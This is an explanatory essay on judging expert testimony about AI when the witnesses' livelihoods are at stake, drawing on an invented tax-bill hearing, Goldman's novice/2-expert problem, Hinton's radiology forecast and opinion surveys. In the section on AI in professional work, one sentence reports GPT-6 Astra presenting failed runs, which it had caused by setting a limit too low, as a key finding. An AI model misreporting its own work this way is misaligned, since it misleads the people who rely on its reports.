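# How to Weigh Expert Testimony About AI When the Experts' Own Jobs Are at Stake

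## Why a witness's stake in AI matters

Expert testimony about artificial intelligence is what professionals, AI developers, academics and forecasters tell others about the present and future abilities of AI systems. Legislatures, regulators and courts rely on it because few of their members can test a system themselves. Much of it comes from people with a stake in the answer. A professional who persuades her audience that AI does her job badly protects her income, and a company that persuades them of the opposite sells more software.

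In an invented example, a state legislature is considering a bill to let software companies prepare and file small-business tax returns without review by a licensed accountant. The president of the state's society of accountants, who has prepared returns for thirty years, tells the committee that AI cannot do her members' work because clients bring incomplete, contradictory records, and the most expensive problem is usually one the client never thought to mention. The next witness runs the product team at a company that sells an AI tax agent, a program that carries a job through many steps on its own. He says the agent already does this work on thousands of returns and makes fewer mistakes than the average preparer. None of the nine legislators who will vote on Thursday has ever prepared a business return or trained an AI model.

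Replacing both witnesses with somebody neutral would exclude most of the knowledge along with the interest. The accountant knows where returns go wrong because she does returns for a living, which is also why she loses if the bill passes. The product manager has seen more AI-made returns than anyone else in the room because his company makes them, and he probably owns some of its stock. A person with no stake in either business is likely to know little about either.

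Independent testers fill some of the gap, though they often depend on the interested party for access. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how far AI is speeding up research at the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help rival developers. METR remained free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, and it described what it had to leave out, but outsiders mostly can't check its conclusions against the evidence. Investors also had reason to care about the result. Newsroom America, in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relayed that AI might be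 doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, and that the company had recently had a "blockbuster IPO".

### The basic terms

Both speeches at the hearing are *testimony*, meaning statements that the speakers ask others to believe on their word. Survey answers and forecasts are also testimony, but a trial that the legislators run themselves, on returns they picked, is not.

The accountant fears *displacement*, which means losing work, income or standing because a machine does what clients used to pay a person to do. For example, a tax preparer is displaced when forty clients leave in one spring for a subscription product.

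She also has a *conflict of interest*, a stake in the outcome that could bias a person's judgment, whether or not it does. Pointing this out doesn't refute her, because everything she says could still be correct. The product manager has a conflict of interest too. Both are *interested witnesses*, people who gain or lose depending on what their audience concludes. He is also an *enthusiast*, someone with money, career, status or hopes invested in AI being capable.

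A stake can distort a witness's judgment through *motivated reasoning*, in which a person reaches the conclusion he wants by searching for and judging evidence unevenly, usually without noticing. A product manager does this when he keeps rerunning a test until his AI agent passes.

*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If she gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance and about seventy occur, she is well calibrated. Neither witness at the hearing gave a probability, so nobody can score their predictions this way.

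The last term is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable a statement is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the society of accountants would declare AI unfit for the work 95 times in 100 if AI were unfit, and 80 times in 100 if it were fit. The ratio is 95 to 80, or about 1.2, so the declaration should barely change anyone's mind. An interested witness may well be right, but she would probably have said the same thing if she were wrong. Her *discount* is how much this reduces the ratio.

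### Goldman's novice and two experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) describes the position the legislators are in, which he calls the novice/2-expert problem. A layperson hears two apparent experts contradict each other and has no opinion of his own in the field, or none he trusts enough to choose between them. A scientist judging another scientist can at least start from her own views on the subject. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime and hears two eyewitnesses disagree. The juror can ask whether each witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Goldman asks what the equivalent checks are when a witness claims expert knowledge.

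He lists five kinds of evidence: the two experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who judge experts (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Some of these are more useful than others to a committee hearing testimony about AI.

A novice has trouble judging experts' arguments, because most of the premises lie inside the field. The legislators cannot tell whether an AI agent handles depreciation properly. Goldman's fallback is to watch how the debate runs. If one expert answers every point the other raises, and the other never has an answer back, that is some sign that the first knows more. He adds that quick, smooth replies are a poor guide, since coached witnesses can give them too. At a hearing where both sides sent their best talker, fluency deserves almost no weight, and a specific question that goes unanswered deserves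 more. If the accountant asks how often the agent catches a problem the client did not raise, and the product manager replies with a figure for arithmetic accuracy, a legislator without tax training can still see that the question was not answered.

Suppose the society also submits four hundred letters from members, all agreeing with its president. Goldman works out how much a second expert's agreement adds. It multiplies the first expert's likelihood ratio by the chance that the second would agree with her if the claim is true, divided by the chance that he would agree with her if it is false. For a blind follower both chances are 1, so the result of the division is 1 and his agreement adds nothing. The same holds for someone who sides with the president 80% of the time whether or not the claim is true, because 0.8 divided by 0.8 is also 1. Four hundred copies of a template letter therefore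 count for about as much as one. Letters from accountants who have never spoken to one another may not count for much more, because the same threatened fees give all of them the same reason to agree when the claim is false. Goldman also worries about this kind of bias, which runs through a whole discipline, and thinks novices will have a hard time detecting it.

Credentials help less here than they usually do. The accountant's license shows that she knows tax, and the product manager's doctorate, if he has one, shows that he knows machine learning, but the committee's question falls between those two fields. Checking credentials can't settle a dispute between two genuine experts, though it can expose an impostor.

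Goldman points out that an expert's interests are often among the easiest things for a novice to discover, and they can matter a great deal. He cites research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies. He argues that a novice who has good evidence of bias in one expert, none in the other, and nothing else to go on should trust the other. This rule doesn't settle whom to trust at the hearing, because both witnesses have a stake and their stakes favor opposite conclusions. Knowing those stakes still helps the committee judge how much each speech should change its view.

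That leaves track records, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best source of evidence. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that date can check. A novice can therefore see that a person who keeps getting such predictions right must know something. Claims about AI can be checked in the same way, and much sooner. In 2024 it took expertise to judge whether an AI agent would prepare a clean partnership return by the spring of 2026; once that spring came, someone could give it the papers and check the result. Goldman concedes that a juror cannot collect the witnesses' records in the middle of a trial, but a committee with staff and a few weeks can. It should select predictions carefully, since a yes-or-no prediction can come true by luck, and "AI will never replace accountants" is too vague to score.

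A novice may lack the expertise to use this evidence well, since it takes knowledge of the field to tell a real rebuttal from an empty one, or a hard forecast from an easy one. Goldman calls his own conclusion "decidedly mixed". This problem affects track records least, because events show whether a forecast was right, so a legislator should look at those first. The legislator should then consider each witness's interests to judge how much to discount the testimony. The number of experts who agree is worth counting only after somebody has checked how they came to agree.

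### Lying, sincere bias and selective attention

Goldman distinguishes lying from subtler ways a stake can distort testimony, and gives the example of an expert whom defendants hire in one lawsuit after another. Her reputation as a defense witness depends on giving strong testimony in the current case, and she may believe everything she says. In sincere bias of this kind, the witness weighs the evidence unevenly but reports her conclusion in good faith.

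Selective attention is a different problem, because the witness may fairly weigh everything she has seen, but her sample is lopsided. Business owners bring an AI-prepared tax return to the accountant only when something has gone wrong with it. The product manager's dashboard counts the returns the agent completed, but not the audit notices that reach customers two years later. The accountant and the product manager could each reason without error from experience and still contradict each other.

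Lying, bias and selective attention need different remedies. An oath, a penalty or a demand for internal documents can help against a liar, because he knows the truth and is hiding it. These measures do very little about a sincere witness, who believes what she swears to. Her bias calls for a procedure that her preferences cannot influence, such as a blind comparison, in which judges mark returns against a standard that everyone accepted beforehand, without knowing whether a person or a machine prepared each one. A blind comparison does not correct for selective attention if the vendor chose the returns, so somebody else has to draw the sample and include the ordinary cases that neither witness sees.

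Seniority does little to protect a witness from bias. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues from the psychological evidence that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices. If a committee mistakes a sincere accountant's bias for lying, it will offend her, lose what she knows about tax, and leave her bias unchanged. A suspicious pattern is also not enough to establish its cause. The gap between 38% and 5% in the cancer-drug studies could come from companies withholding bad results, from researchers interpreting ambiguous results favorably, or from companies paying only for studies of drugs that already looked promising.

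### What AI does in professional work in late 2026

Testimony about AI also goes out of date quickly. A witness who formed her view on the chatbots of 2023 is describing tools that her competitors no longer use. METR tracks the change with the time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025, and on METR's original chart it doubled every four months, as Newsroom America reported. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Agents now do office work too. OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra as able to fill in online forms, update customer records and organize a calendar, and on Mercor's *APEX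 Benchmarks* the best agent scored 75.5% on multi-hour tasks from investment banking, corporate law and consulting. AI does less well at work that calls for judgment. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models the regular tasks of Epoch AI, a group that studies AI progress, and marked the output as they would a colleague's. The top two models met 65% of the standard, and an editor would have rejected or sent back every piece. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under test. Hong (2026) later tried six models, including the two newest leaders, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard. But Epoch has already handed part of its routine chart-making to AI.

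Results vary so much that a witness can choose a number that suits her interests. The accountant could cite *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), whose deliberately hard test covers eleven fields, including law and finance. The best model scored 12% on it at its launch in early November. She could also cite the commentator Ramez Naam (2026), who calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that estimates built on METR's benchmark are 33 times longer than the task lengths OpenAI measured in its own offices, and 41 times longer than Google's. The product manager could cite Mercor's 75.5%, and neither witness would be lying. Few of the testers are disinterested either. Mercor supplies AI developers with expert-written tasks, OpenAI sells the model it describes, and Epoch's staff were grading a machine's performance at their own jobs.

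*DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI on tax work, comes from Surge AI, another company that sells data to AI developers. In one case, a client named Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024, asks whether to close the sale in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that on either date she would still meet the residence rule for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gain, which requires a seller to have lived in the home for two of the previous five years. It did not tell her that she would stop meeting the rule around the end of August 2027, so a long delay in the sale could cost her the whole exclusion. The product manager could print that answer in his brochure because everything in it is correct, and the accountant could read it to the committee as an example of the problem that a client never thinks to mention.

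## Separate the claims in the testimony

When the accountant tells the committee that AI cannot do her members' work, she is making at least five separate claims, about how well AI performs a defined task now, what else the job involves, how fast AI is improving, whether law and institutions will allow its use, and how results change when people use it. She could be right about only some of them, and she has learned far more about some than others from thirty years of preparing returns.

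Testers can measure how well AI performs a defined task, so a witness's opinion should count least on claims of this kind. The people who know the answer have run a blind comparison on tax returns that neither side picked. They still need a professional to define a correct return, and self-interest can influence that definition. An accountant can set a standard that half of her own association's members would fail, and a vendor can set one that leaves out most of what clients pay for.

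Practitioners, their clients, and anyone who has tracked how practitioners spend their week know best what else the job involves. But practitioners are tempted to describe their hardest hour as typical, and developers are tempted to treat the part their product does as the whole job.

A tax preparer doesn't learn how fast AI is improving by preparing tax returns. Testers who give successive models the same tasks know something about it, and developers know more because they see models before release. But developers also use their forecasts to raise money, and professionals whose jobs are threatened benefit from saying "AI can't" without specifying a date.

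Regulators, insurers and payers know the current rules. Predictions about future rules are harder to judge, because the witness may be lobbying for the outcome she predicts. In the invented hearing, the committee is considering a bill that would change the law, so "the law requires a licensed accountant" is not an argument against the bill.

Claims about results concern errors, costs and the amount of work once people rely on the tool. Neither witness sees much of this. A tax agency with records from before and after the tool was adopted sees more, as do researchers who run a randomized trial. Each side can still choose the outcome that suits it, such as hours saved or mistakes made.

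### Hinton's forecast and the replies

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, made a famous forecast about radiologists, the physicians who interpret medical images such as X-rays and CT scans. He told a machine learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would obviously "do better than radiologists" in five years or less. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and hasn't looked down. He also said, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." Some retellings drop that hedge, but a radiology trainee quoted it in The New Republic in 2024.

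Hinton was an enthusiast as well as an expert. He worked for Google at the time. The University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* describes his passion for medical uses of deep learning and his first wife's death from ovarian cancer.

The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction from his prescription. Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic task was within his expertise. His prescription, to stop training radiologists, also depended on the rest of the job, the rules, and the demand for scans, about which he had no special knowledge. Nobody on stage objected, and Gans admits he found the argument compelling that day. *Prediction Machines*, a book Gans later co-wrote, responded by listing five roles that would remain for humans in the short and medium term: choosing the image, using live images during procedures, interpreting the machine's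 output, training machines on new technologies, and overriding the machine. The book left open whether radiologists would fill them.

Matthew Callstrom, the chair of radiology at the Mayo Clinic, recalls that his department did not expect AI to replace radiologists. "We knew how hard it is and all that is involved," he told Lohr (2025) in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*. He said this in 2025, when he knew how things had turned out, so the department's behavior is better evidence than his memory. In 2016 its leaders set up a group to assess the threat, then invested in AI tools of their own. The department now has an AI team of 40, and its staff of radiologists has grown 55%, to more than 400. Other radiologists were less confident. Shadpour Demehri of Johns Hopkins remembers anxiety in the field around 2015 and 2016, and the trainee in The New Republic knew people who chose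 other careers because of predictions that AI would replace radiologists.

Hinton has since corrected himself. In an email to Lohr, he said that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about timing but not direction. In a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, he said he had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who didn't much like people and took a job that consisted of interpreting scans. He had also failed to see that cheaper reading would lead doctors to order more scans. He still expects AI to read nearly all of them eventually. The trainee fairly complains that predictions like this can always be updated, but Hinton has at least given numbers. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he thinks he underestimated the timeline by a factor of about three, which would change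 five years to fifteen and move the date to about 2031.

### Employment, pay and vacancies

Radiologists are doing very well. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown about 10% in ten years, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer, who spoke to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) for *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*. The medical site Medscape put their average pay at $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa) gives a lower figure for that year, $520,000, which is still 48% above 2015. The recruiting platform RadBoard counted 7,469 active job postings in May 2026, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. American radiology residency programs offered a record 1,208 positions in 2025.

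The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that radiology employment will grow 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, as CNN reported in *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026). Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* cites an American College of Radiology forecast of 26% growth over thirty years. The College is forecasting the supply of radiologists, which can differ from the number hospitals will need.

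Some of the evidence cited about radiologists concerns a different job. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports that the San Francisco Bay Area is short about 600 imaging workers, but these are technologists, who operate the scanners and don't need a medical degree. Jones and his co-author also have a stake, because both run programs that train people for such careers.

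### AI reading scans alone

Those figures don't measure how well AI reads a scan. In September 2025, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* compared general-purpose AI models with people on 50 difficult cases. Radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Developers have since replaced all of those models, and none was built specifically for medical images.

A specialist system did much better a year later. RADAR, from Alibaba's DAMO Academy and a Zhejiang University hospital, checks abdominal CT scans for 146 findings. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported its results, published in *Science*, in *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026). RADAR's average AUC was 0.913 on the developers' own hospital data and about 0.895 at eight outside centers. AUC is the chance that a system scores a random scan with the finding above a random scan without it, so 0.5 is guessing and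 1 is perfect. In a reading test against 26 radiologists from 14 hospitals, RADAR alone was more accurate than 23 of them, and the three who did better were all senior. This is the best evidence for Hinton's side, though it comes from the system's developers and covers only the abdomen.

### AI reading scans with radiologists

The strongest evidence on the combination comes from a Swedish randomized trial of breast screening, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). About 106,000 women had their mammograms read either by the standard method, two radiologists per examination, or with AI support. The AI assigned each examination to one radiologist or two and helped them detect cancers. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity,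 the share of healthy women screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per thousand women against 1.76 without. Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. The women entered the trial in 2021 and 2022, so even this 2026 result describes older software.

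RADAR also helped the 26 radiologists in its reading test. *RADAR* reports that their sensitivity rose about 10%, and 新智元 reports that their reading time fell 30.7%. Xiao Wenbo, who heads radiology at the hospital, warns that junior doctors write reports close to a senior's standard with the AI but drop back to their old level without it.

Good test results have misled hospitals before. As Mousa recounts, early computer-aided detection did well in trials on mammograms, the US government approved it in 1998, and by 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74% of the country's mammograms. But in a study of 430,000 mammograms from community clinics, the clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. The Swedish trial deserves more weight than those early tests because it followed women through real screening.

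### What each side got right

Hinton's five-year forecast for AI reading scans was wrong, but his ten-year forecast was much closer. Mousa notes that by 2017 a model called CheXNet could beat a panel of radiologists at spotting pneumonia, but accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points when a tool is used on scans from another hospital. RADAR held up better than that at outside hospitals, but it does not read brain scans or ultrasounds, so the claim "better than radiologists" is still too broad.

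Hinton's critics also have trouble judging how fast AI is improving. In May 2025 the radiologist Charles Kahn told Lohr that AI tools "for the most part look for one thing". That was true then, but sixteen months later RADAR was looking for 146. Gans, commenting on Mousa's article, thought AI was "far, far away" from diagnosing an image without a prompt about what to look for, but RADAR already comes close to that for the abdomen.

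The radiologists and economists were right about the rest of the job. Forecasters "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology", as the radiologist John Mongan put it in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy*. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which staff radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. But that average doesn't fit everyone. Jeff Chang, who now runs an AI company, used to read 150 to 200 studies in a single night shift, which sounds a lot like Hinton's student. A radiologist who says her job is mostly consultation may be describing her own work accurately, but not that of a colleague who reads scans from home at night.

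Hinton's remarks don't address law or institutions, and none of the five roles in *Prediction Machines* is a legal one. Yet Medicare and Medicaid, the big American public insurers, pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read, and many malpractice policies exclude diagnoses that software makes by itself. Europe has started to loosen its rules. Constantin (2026) describes in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* how the Berlin company Vara won an EU certificate in September 2026 for AI that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist looking at them. All other examinations still go to at least one radiologist. Constantin adds that Vara's headline study tested a different mode of the product, so the certificate is better evidence that this use is allowed than that it is accurate.

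Hinton also missed that faster reading could increase demand for scans, though there was a precedent. When a Vancouver hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists' productivity rose 27% on plain X-rays and 98% on CT within a year. Imaging per insured American rose 60% between 2000 and 2008, and Mousa reports no layoffs.

### Why high employment does not prove that AI reads badly

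Suppose 100 radiologists spend 36% of their time reading images, and AI cuts reading time by 30.7%, as in the RADAR test. That frees about 11% of their hours, so 89 people could do the same work. Now suppose the number of scans grows by 25%, about as much as American caseloads grew between 2018 and early 2025, and the radiologists' other work grows at the same rate. The group would then need 111 people, so it would be hiring even though AI had made reading faster.

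Payment rules have the same effect. A hospital that can't bill without a physician's final read will keep its radiologists whether the AI is poor or superb. High employment is therefore about as likely in either case, so its likelihood ratio on the question of the AI's reading skill is close to 1. High employment does show that AI had not displaced radiologists as a profession by 2026, and that Hinton's advice to stop training them was bad.

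Gans reasons that if a profession this exposed survives, people in other jobs can worry less. This is too optimistic, because many other jobs have no payment rule to protect them and no waiting list of customers. Hinton gives the example of call centers, where he thinks lower costs won't create much new demand. Mousa's example is content moderation, where machines already make 94% of the decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram.

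### A form for splitting testimony

A committee's staff can sort any witness's statement into a table with one row for each claim. The date column matters because Kahn's remark about AI tools is accurate when dated "May 2025" but misleading without the date. Here is the form for the tax bill. If the staff can't fill a cell, they can ask the witness for the missing information.

| Claim | Measure | Date | Source of knowledge |
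|---|---|---|---|
| The agent prepares a small-business return as well as a licensed preparer does | Share of returns with an error that changes the tax owed, in a blind comparison | Month of the test and version of the agent | Testers who drew the sample themselves |
| The job also includes finding problems the client never mentions | Hours spent on this per client, and how often it changes the return | Year of the time records | Preparers' logs, checked against clients' accounts |
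| Agents will (or won't) find those problems within three years | Scores of successive models on the same returns | Release date of each model, and the deadline for the forecast | Testers who repeat the same test; developers, for unreleased models |
| Insurers and the tax agency will accept a return that no accountant has reviewed | Wording of the statute, agency rules and insurance policies | Date each took effect, and any change under debate | Regulators and insurers |
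| Clients will end up with fewer mistakes at lower cost | Penalties, amended returns and total fees, with and without the agent | A period long enough for audit notices to arrive | The tax agency's records, or a randomized trial |

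## List each witness's interests and which way they push

After splitting a speech into claims, the committee's staff can list what the witness stands to gain or lose if the committee believes each one. This *interest ledger* covers seven kinds of stake: income, equity (shares or ownership), status among colleagues, identity, recruitment to the profession, legal exposure, and past public statements. For each stake, the staff record whether it pushes the witness toward "AI can do this" or "AI can't", how large it is (in dollars where possible), and when the gain or loss would arrive.

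The staff should fill in the direction column before they read the testimony. Anyone who already knows what a witness said can find a motive for it, and a ledger written that way would discredit every witness equally. If the staff don't know which way an interest pushes, they should write "unknown" and ask the witness.

Suppose the accountant takes home $200,000 a year, 40% of it from small-business returns, and the bill would cost her half of that work. She would lose $40,000 a year starting next filing season, which gives her a reason to say AI can't do the job. She also owns $10,000 of stock in a company that makes AI tax software. If the bill raised the share price by 20%, she would gain $2,000 once. Both interests belong on the list, but the first is much larger.

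Her other interests are harder to weigh. In 2023 she told a newspaper that no machine would ever prepare a partnership return, and she would be embarrassed to take it back. If she signs returns that an AI agent prepared, she may have to pay for its mistakes, which gives her a reason to be cautious. She would still have a stake if she retired, because she hopes to sell her practice, and a buyer will pay less for it if AI looks likely to take the clients.

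Identity can matter even to someone who would lose no money. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India, and asked those with jobs how large a guaranteed income would persuade them to quit. One in five would keep their jobs even if offered 120% of their salary. They may resist the idea that a machine does their job well, whatever compensation the committee offers.

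Staff can't rely on published scores of each occupation's exposure to AI to fill in the ledger. These scores estimate how much of a job AI could do. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) explains that this doesn't settle whether AI will displace a worker or let her concentrate on the rest of the job, so a score doesn't show which way a witness's interest pushes. It is also a poor guide to how large that interest is, because people in highly exposed occupations tend to have the money, skills and contacts to adapt, according to *AI Exposure Scores* (2026).

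Here is a short ledger for seven people who might testify on the tax bill.

| Witness | Reasons to say AI does the job well | Reasons to say AI does it badly | When the largest stake arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practising accountant | Savings if she uses the agent herself; software shares | Fees; pride in her skill; liability for returns she signs | Next filing season |
| Accountants' society | Income from courses on AI | Members' dues; new students; the value of the license | Over several years, as students choose careers |
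| Union of tax-office clerks | A stronger case for job protection in the contract | A stronger case against replacing members now | Next contract negotiation |
| AI company employee | Salary, stock options and sales | The company's liability if customers rely on unchecked returns | When she can sell her shares |
| Investor | Shares in the agent's maker | Shares in accounting firms or a rival | Planned date of sale |
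| Academic AI researcher | Grants, consulting fees, a possible job in industry | A reputation built on criticizing current methods | Next grant or job application |
| Consultant | Clients pay for advice about AI only if it matters | Clients pay for help only if AI is hard to use | Next contract |

### Stakes that push both ways

All seven witnesses have entries in both middle columns, so you can't predict what a witness wants the committee to believe from a job title alone. The product manager may tell the legislators that his agent beats the average preparer, while his company tells customers in its terms of service to check every return. The company wants the sale but doesn't want to pay the penalties. A legislator should ask to see the terms.

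Unions sometimes gain by emphasizing what AI can do. SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, struck against video game companies for nearly eleven months over AI. In July 2025 its members ratified a contract that requires companies to get a performer's consent before making a digital replica of her. The union would have had little reason to strike if AI could not copy a performer's voice or movements. But a union fighting layoffs this year has an incentive to persuade the employer that AI will fail.

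Professional societies need students to keep applying, so they have a reason to downplay AI. The American College of Radiology's growth forecast might reassure a medical student who has heard Hinton's advice. But it could also weaken the case for funding more training places, so we can't infer a motive from the forecast alone. Jones, whose training programs need students, has a more obvious interest in reporting a shortage of imaging workers.

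A doctor can have interests that push in both directions. Jeff Chang, the night-shift radiologist turned AI executive, presumably owns part of his company. If he testified as "a radiologist", a committee would expect him to defend radiologists' work, but he probably has a larger stake in the software.

Academics can have two employers as well. Jacobs lists affiliations with the University of Oxford and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, which also supported his survey. DeepMind might prefer a finding that workers are relaxed about AI, or one that AI is powerful enough to worry them, so his ledger needs an entry for DeepMind with "unclear" in the direction column.

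### AI experts and the public

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, compared 1,013 AI experts with 5,410 American adults for the Pew Research Center. Both surveys ran between August and October 2024. The adults came from a random national panel. The experts were drawn from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, and their answers represent only the people who replied.

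| View of AI over the next 20 years, or of AI's effect on them | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| It will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| It will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| It will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| It will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |

In June 2026, 71% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from two years earlier, according to the Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people’s jobs than 2 years ago*.

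We would expect these gaps if experts' stakes influenced their opinions, but there are other explanations. Optimists may be more likely to go into AI. Experts may also be right because they know more, or their social circles may mislead them. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that nearly 80% of the experts thought people in the United States interact with AI at least several times a day. Only 27% of adults agreed, though some of them may use AI without noticing.

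Comparing experts with one another is more useful, because their knowledge is roughly equal. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. The gap looks like an effect of the employer, but people who distrust companies may also avoid working for them, and the question was about responsibility rather than what AI can do. Employers also can't fully explain experts' views, since 63% of the men and 36% of the women expected AI to be good for the country.

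The same interest can push a witness different ways on different claims, so each interest needs a direction for each claim. A person with a career in AI has reason to say both that AI is powerful and that it won't hurt anyone much. For example, the experts were less worried than the public about jobs in general, but nearly twice as likely as the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers, a forecast that depends partly on whether a machine can drive.

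### People worry more about other jobs than their own

Workers often expect AI to disrupt the economy but not their own jobs. In *What workers are saying about AI*, written for the polling company Ipsos, Young and Mendez report that only 6% of American workers think AI will replace their own job. In a June 2026 Ipsos poll for the Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group, about two-thirds of workers expected AI to make work worse by eliminating jobs and increasing pressure, according to NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026).

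The gap is just as large within an industry. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston added questions about AI to a national survey of about 1,300 household heads in December 2025. *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* reports that just over 10% of workers feared losing their own job to AI, about double the share a year earlier, but 60% expected layoffs or fewer workers in their industry. In trade, manufacturing and transportation, the figures were 3% and 65%.

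Most of these people could be right, so this isn't necessarily wishful thinking. If an industry is about to cut 5% of its workers, all of them can correctly expect layoffs, and 95% can correctly expect to stay. The two questions also differ, since one is about worry and the other is about what will happen. To find bias, researchers would have to ask each worker for the chance that she will lose her job and the chance that a typical colleague will. If workers are unbiased, the average answers to those two questions should be equal.

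The pattern doesn't hold everywhere, either. Jacobs found that British and American workers thought AI would be worse for society than for themselves, while workers in Denmark and especially India thought the opposite. His Indian respondents were mostly urban, white-collar graduates, so they don't represent the country. Still, the reversal in two of the four countries means self-protection can't be a fixed habit of mind.

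### When AI researchers expected to be replaced

AI researchers have also been asked about their own jobs, and their interests are mixed. They lose work if AI can do research, but many have spent their careers trying to make AI capable.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey answered by 352 researchers, 21% of those contacted. Respondents who had been undergraduates in North America gave a median of 41 years until a machine could do a surgeon's job and about 124 years until one could do an AI researcher's. The medians were 46 and 80 years for those who had been undergraduates in Europe, and 31 and 109 years for those in Asia.

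Respondents as a whole gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at *every task* within 45 years. That includes AI research, so their later forecast for automating AI researchers' jobs contradicts this one. Wording explains part of the gap, because researchers consistently give later dates when a survey asks about occupations instead of tasks. But it doesn't explain why they expected surgery, also listed as an occupation, to be automated decades sooner than their own work. They may have been flattering themselves. Surgery may also have looked simpler because they knew the difficulties of their own work and had probably never performed an operation. Their estimates for their own job look much too long now that AI may be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

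Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the estimated date for automating AI researchers' work moved about 22 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, while the date for surgeons moved about six years earlier. But when respondents named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, compared with 56 for health care. Respondents skipped the question about AI researchers more than any other, but that doesn't reveal much, because 90% of those who saw one version of it still answered.

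AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had a response rate of 15%, and Grace, Stewart and their co-authors found that researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to reply as the average person they contacted. The survey therefore probably underrepresents the people with the most stock options.

Later evidence covers only parts of the job. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, the participants unanimously expected automation over the next five years to focus on coding and debugging, not on forming hypotheses or analyzing results. That forecast is suspiciously convenient for them, since it leaves the most prestigious part of the job to humans. But agents have done better at coding than at judgment, as Epoch found when it tried to automate its own work.

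In late 2025 a panel of AI scientists, economists and other experts underestimated AI even at coding. Their median forecast was that AI would score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Pride in human programming might explain the low forecast, but people can also underestimate AI without having a job to protect. The panel included superforecasters, generalists selected for an outstanding record on scored questions, and their forecasts were similar to the experts' across most topics.

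### Does exposure lower a person's opinion of AI?

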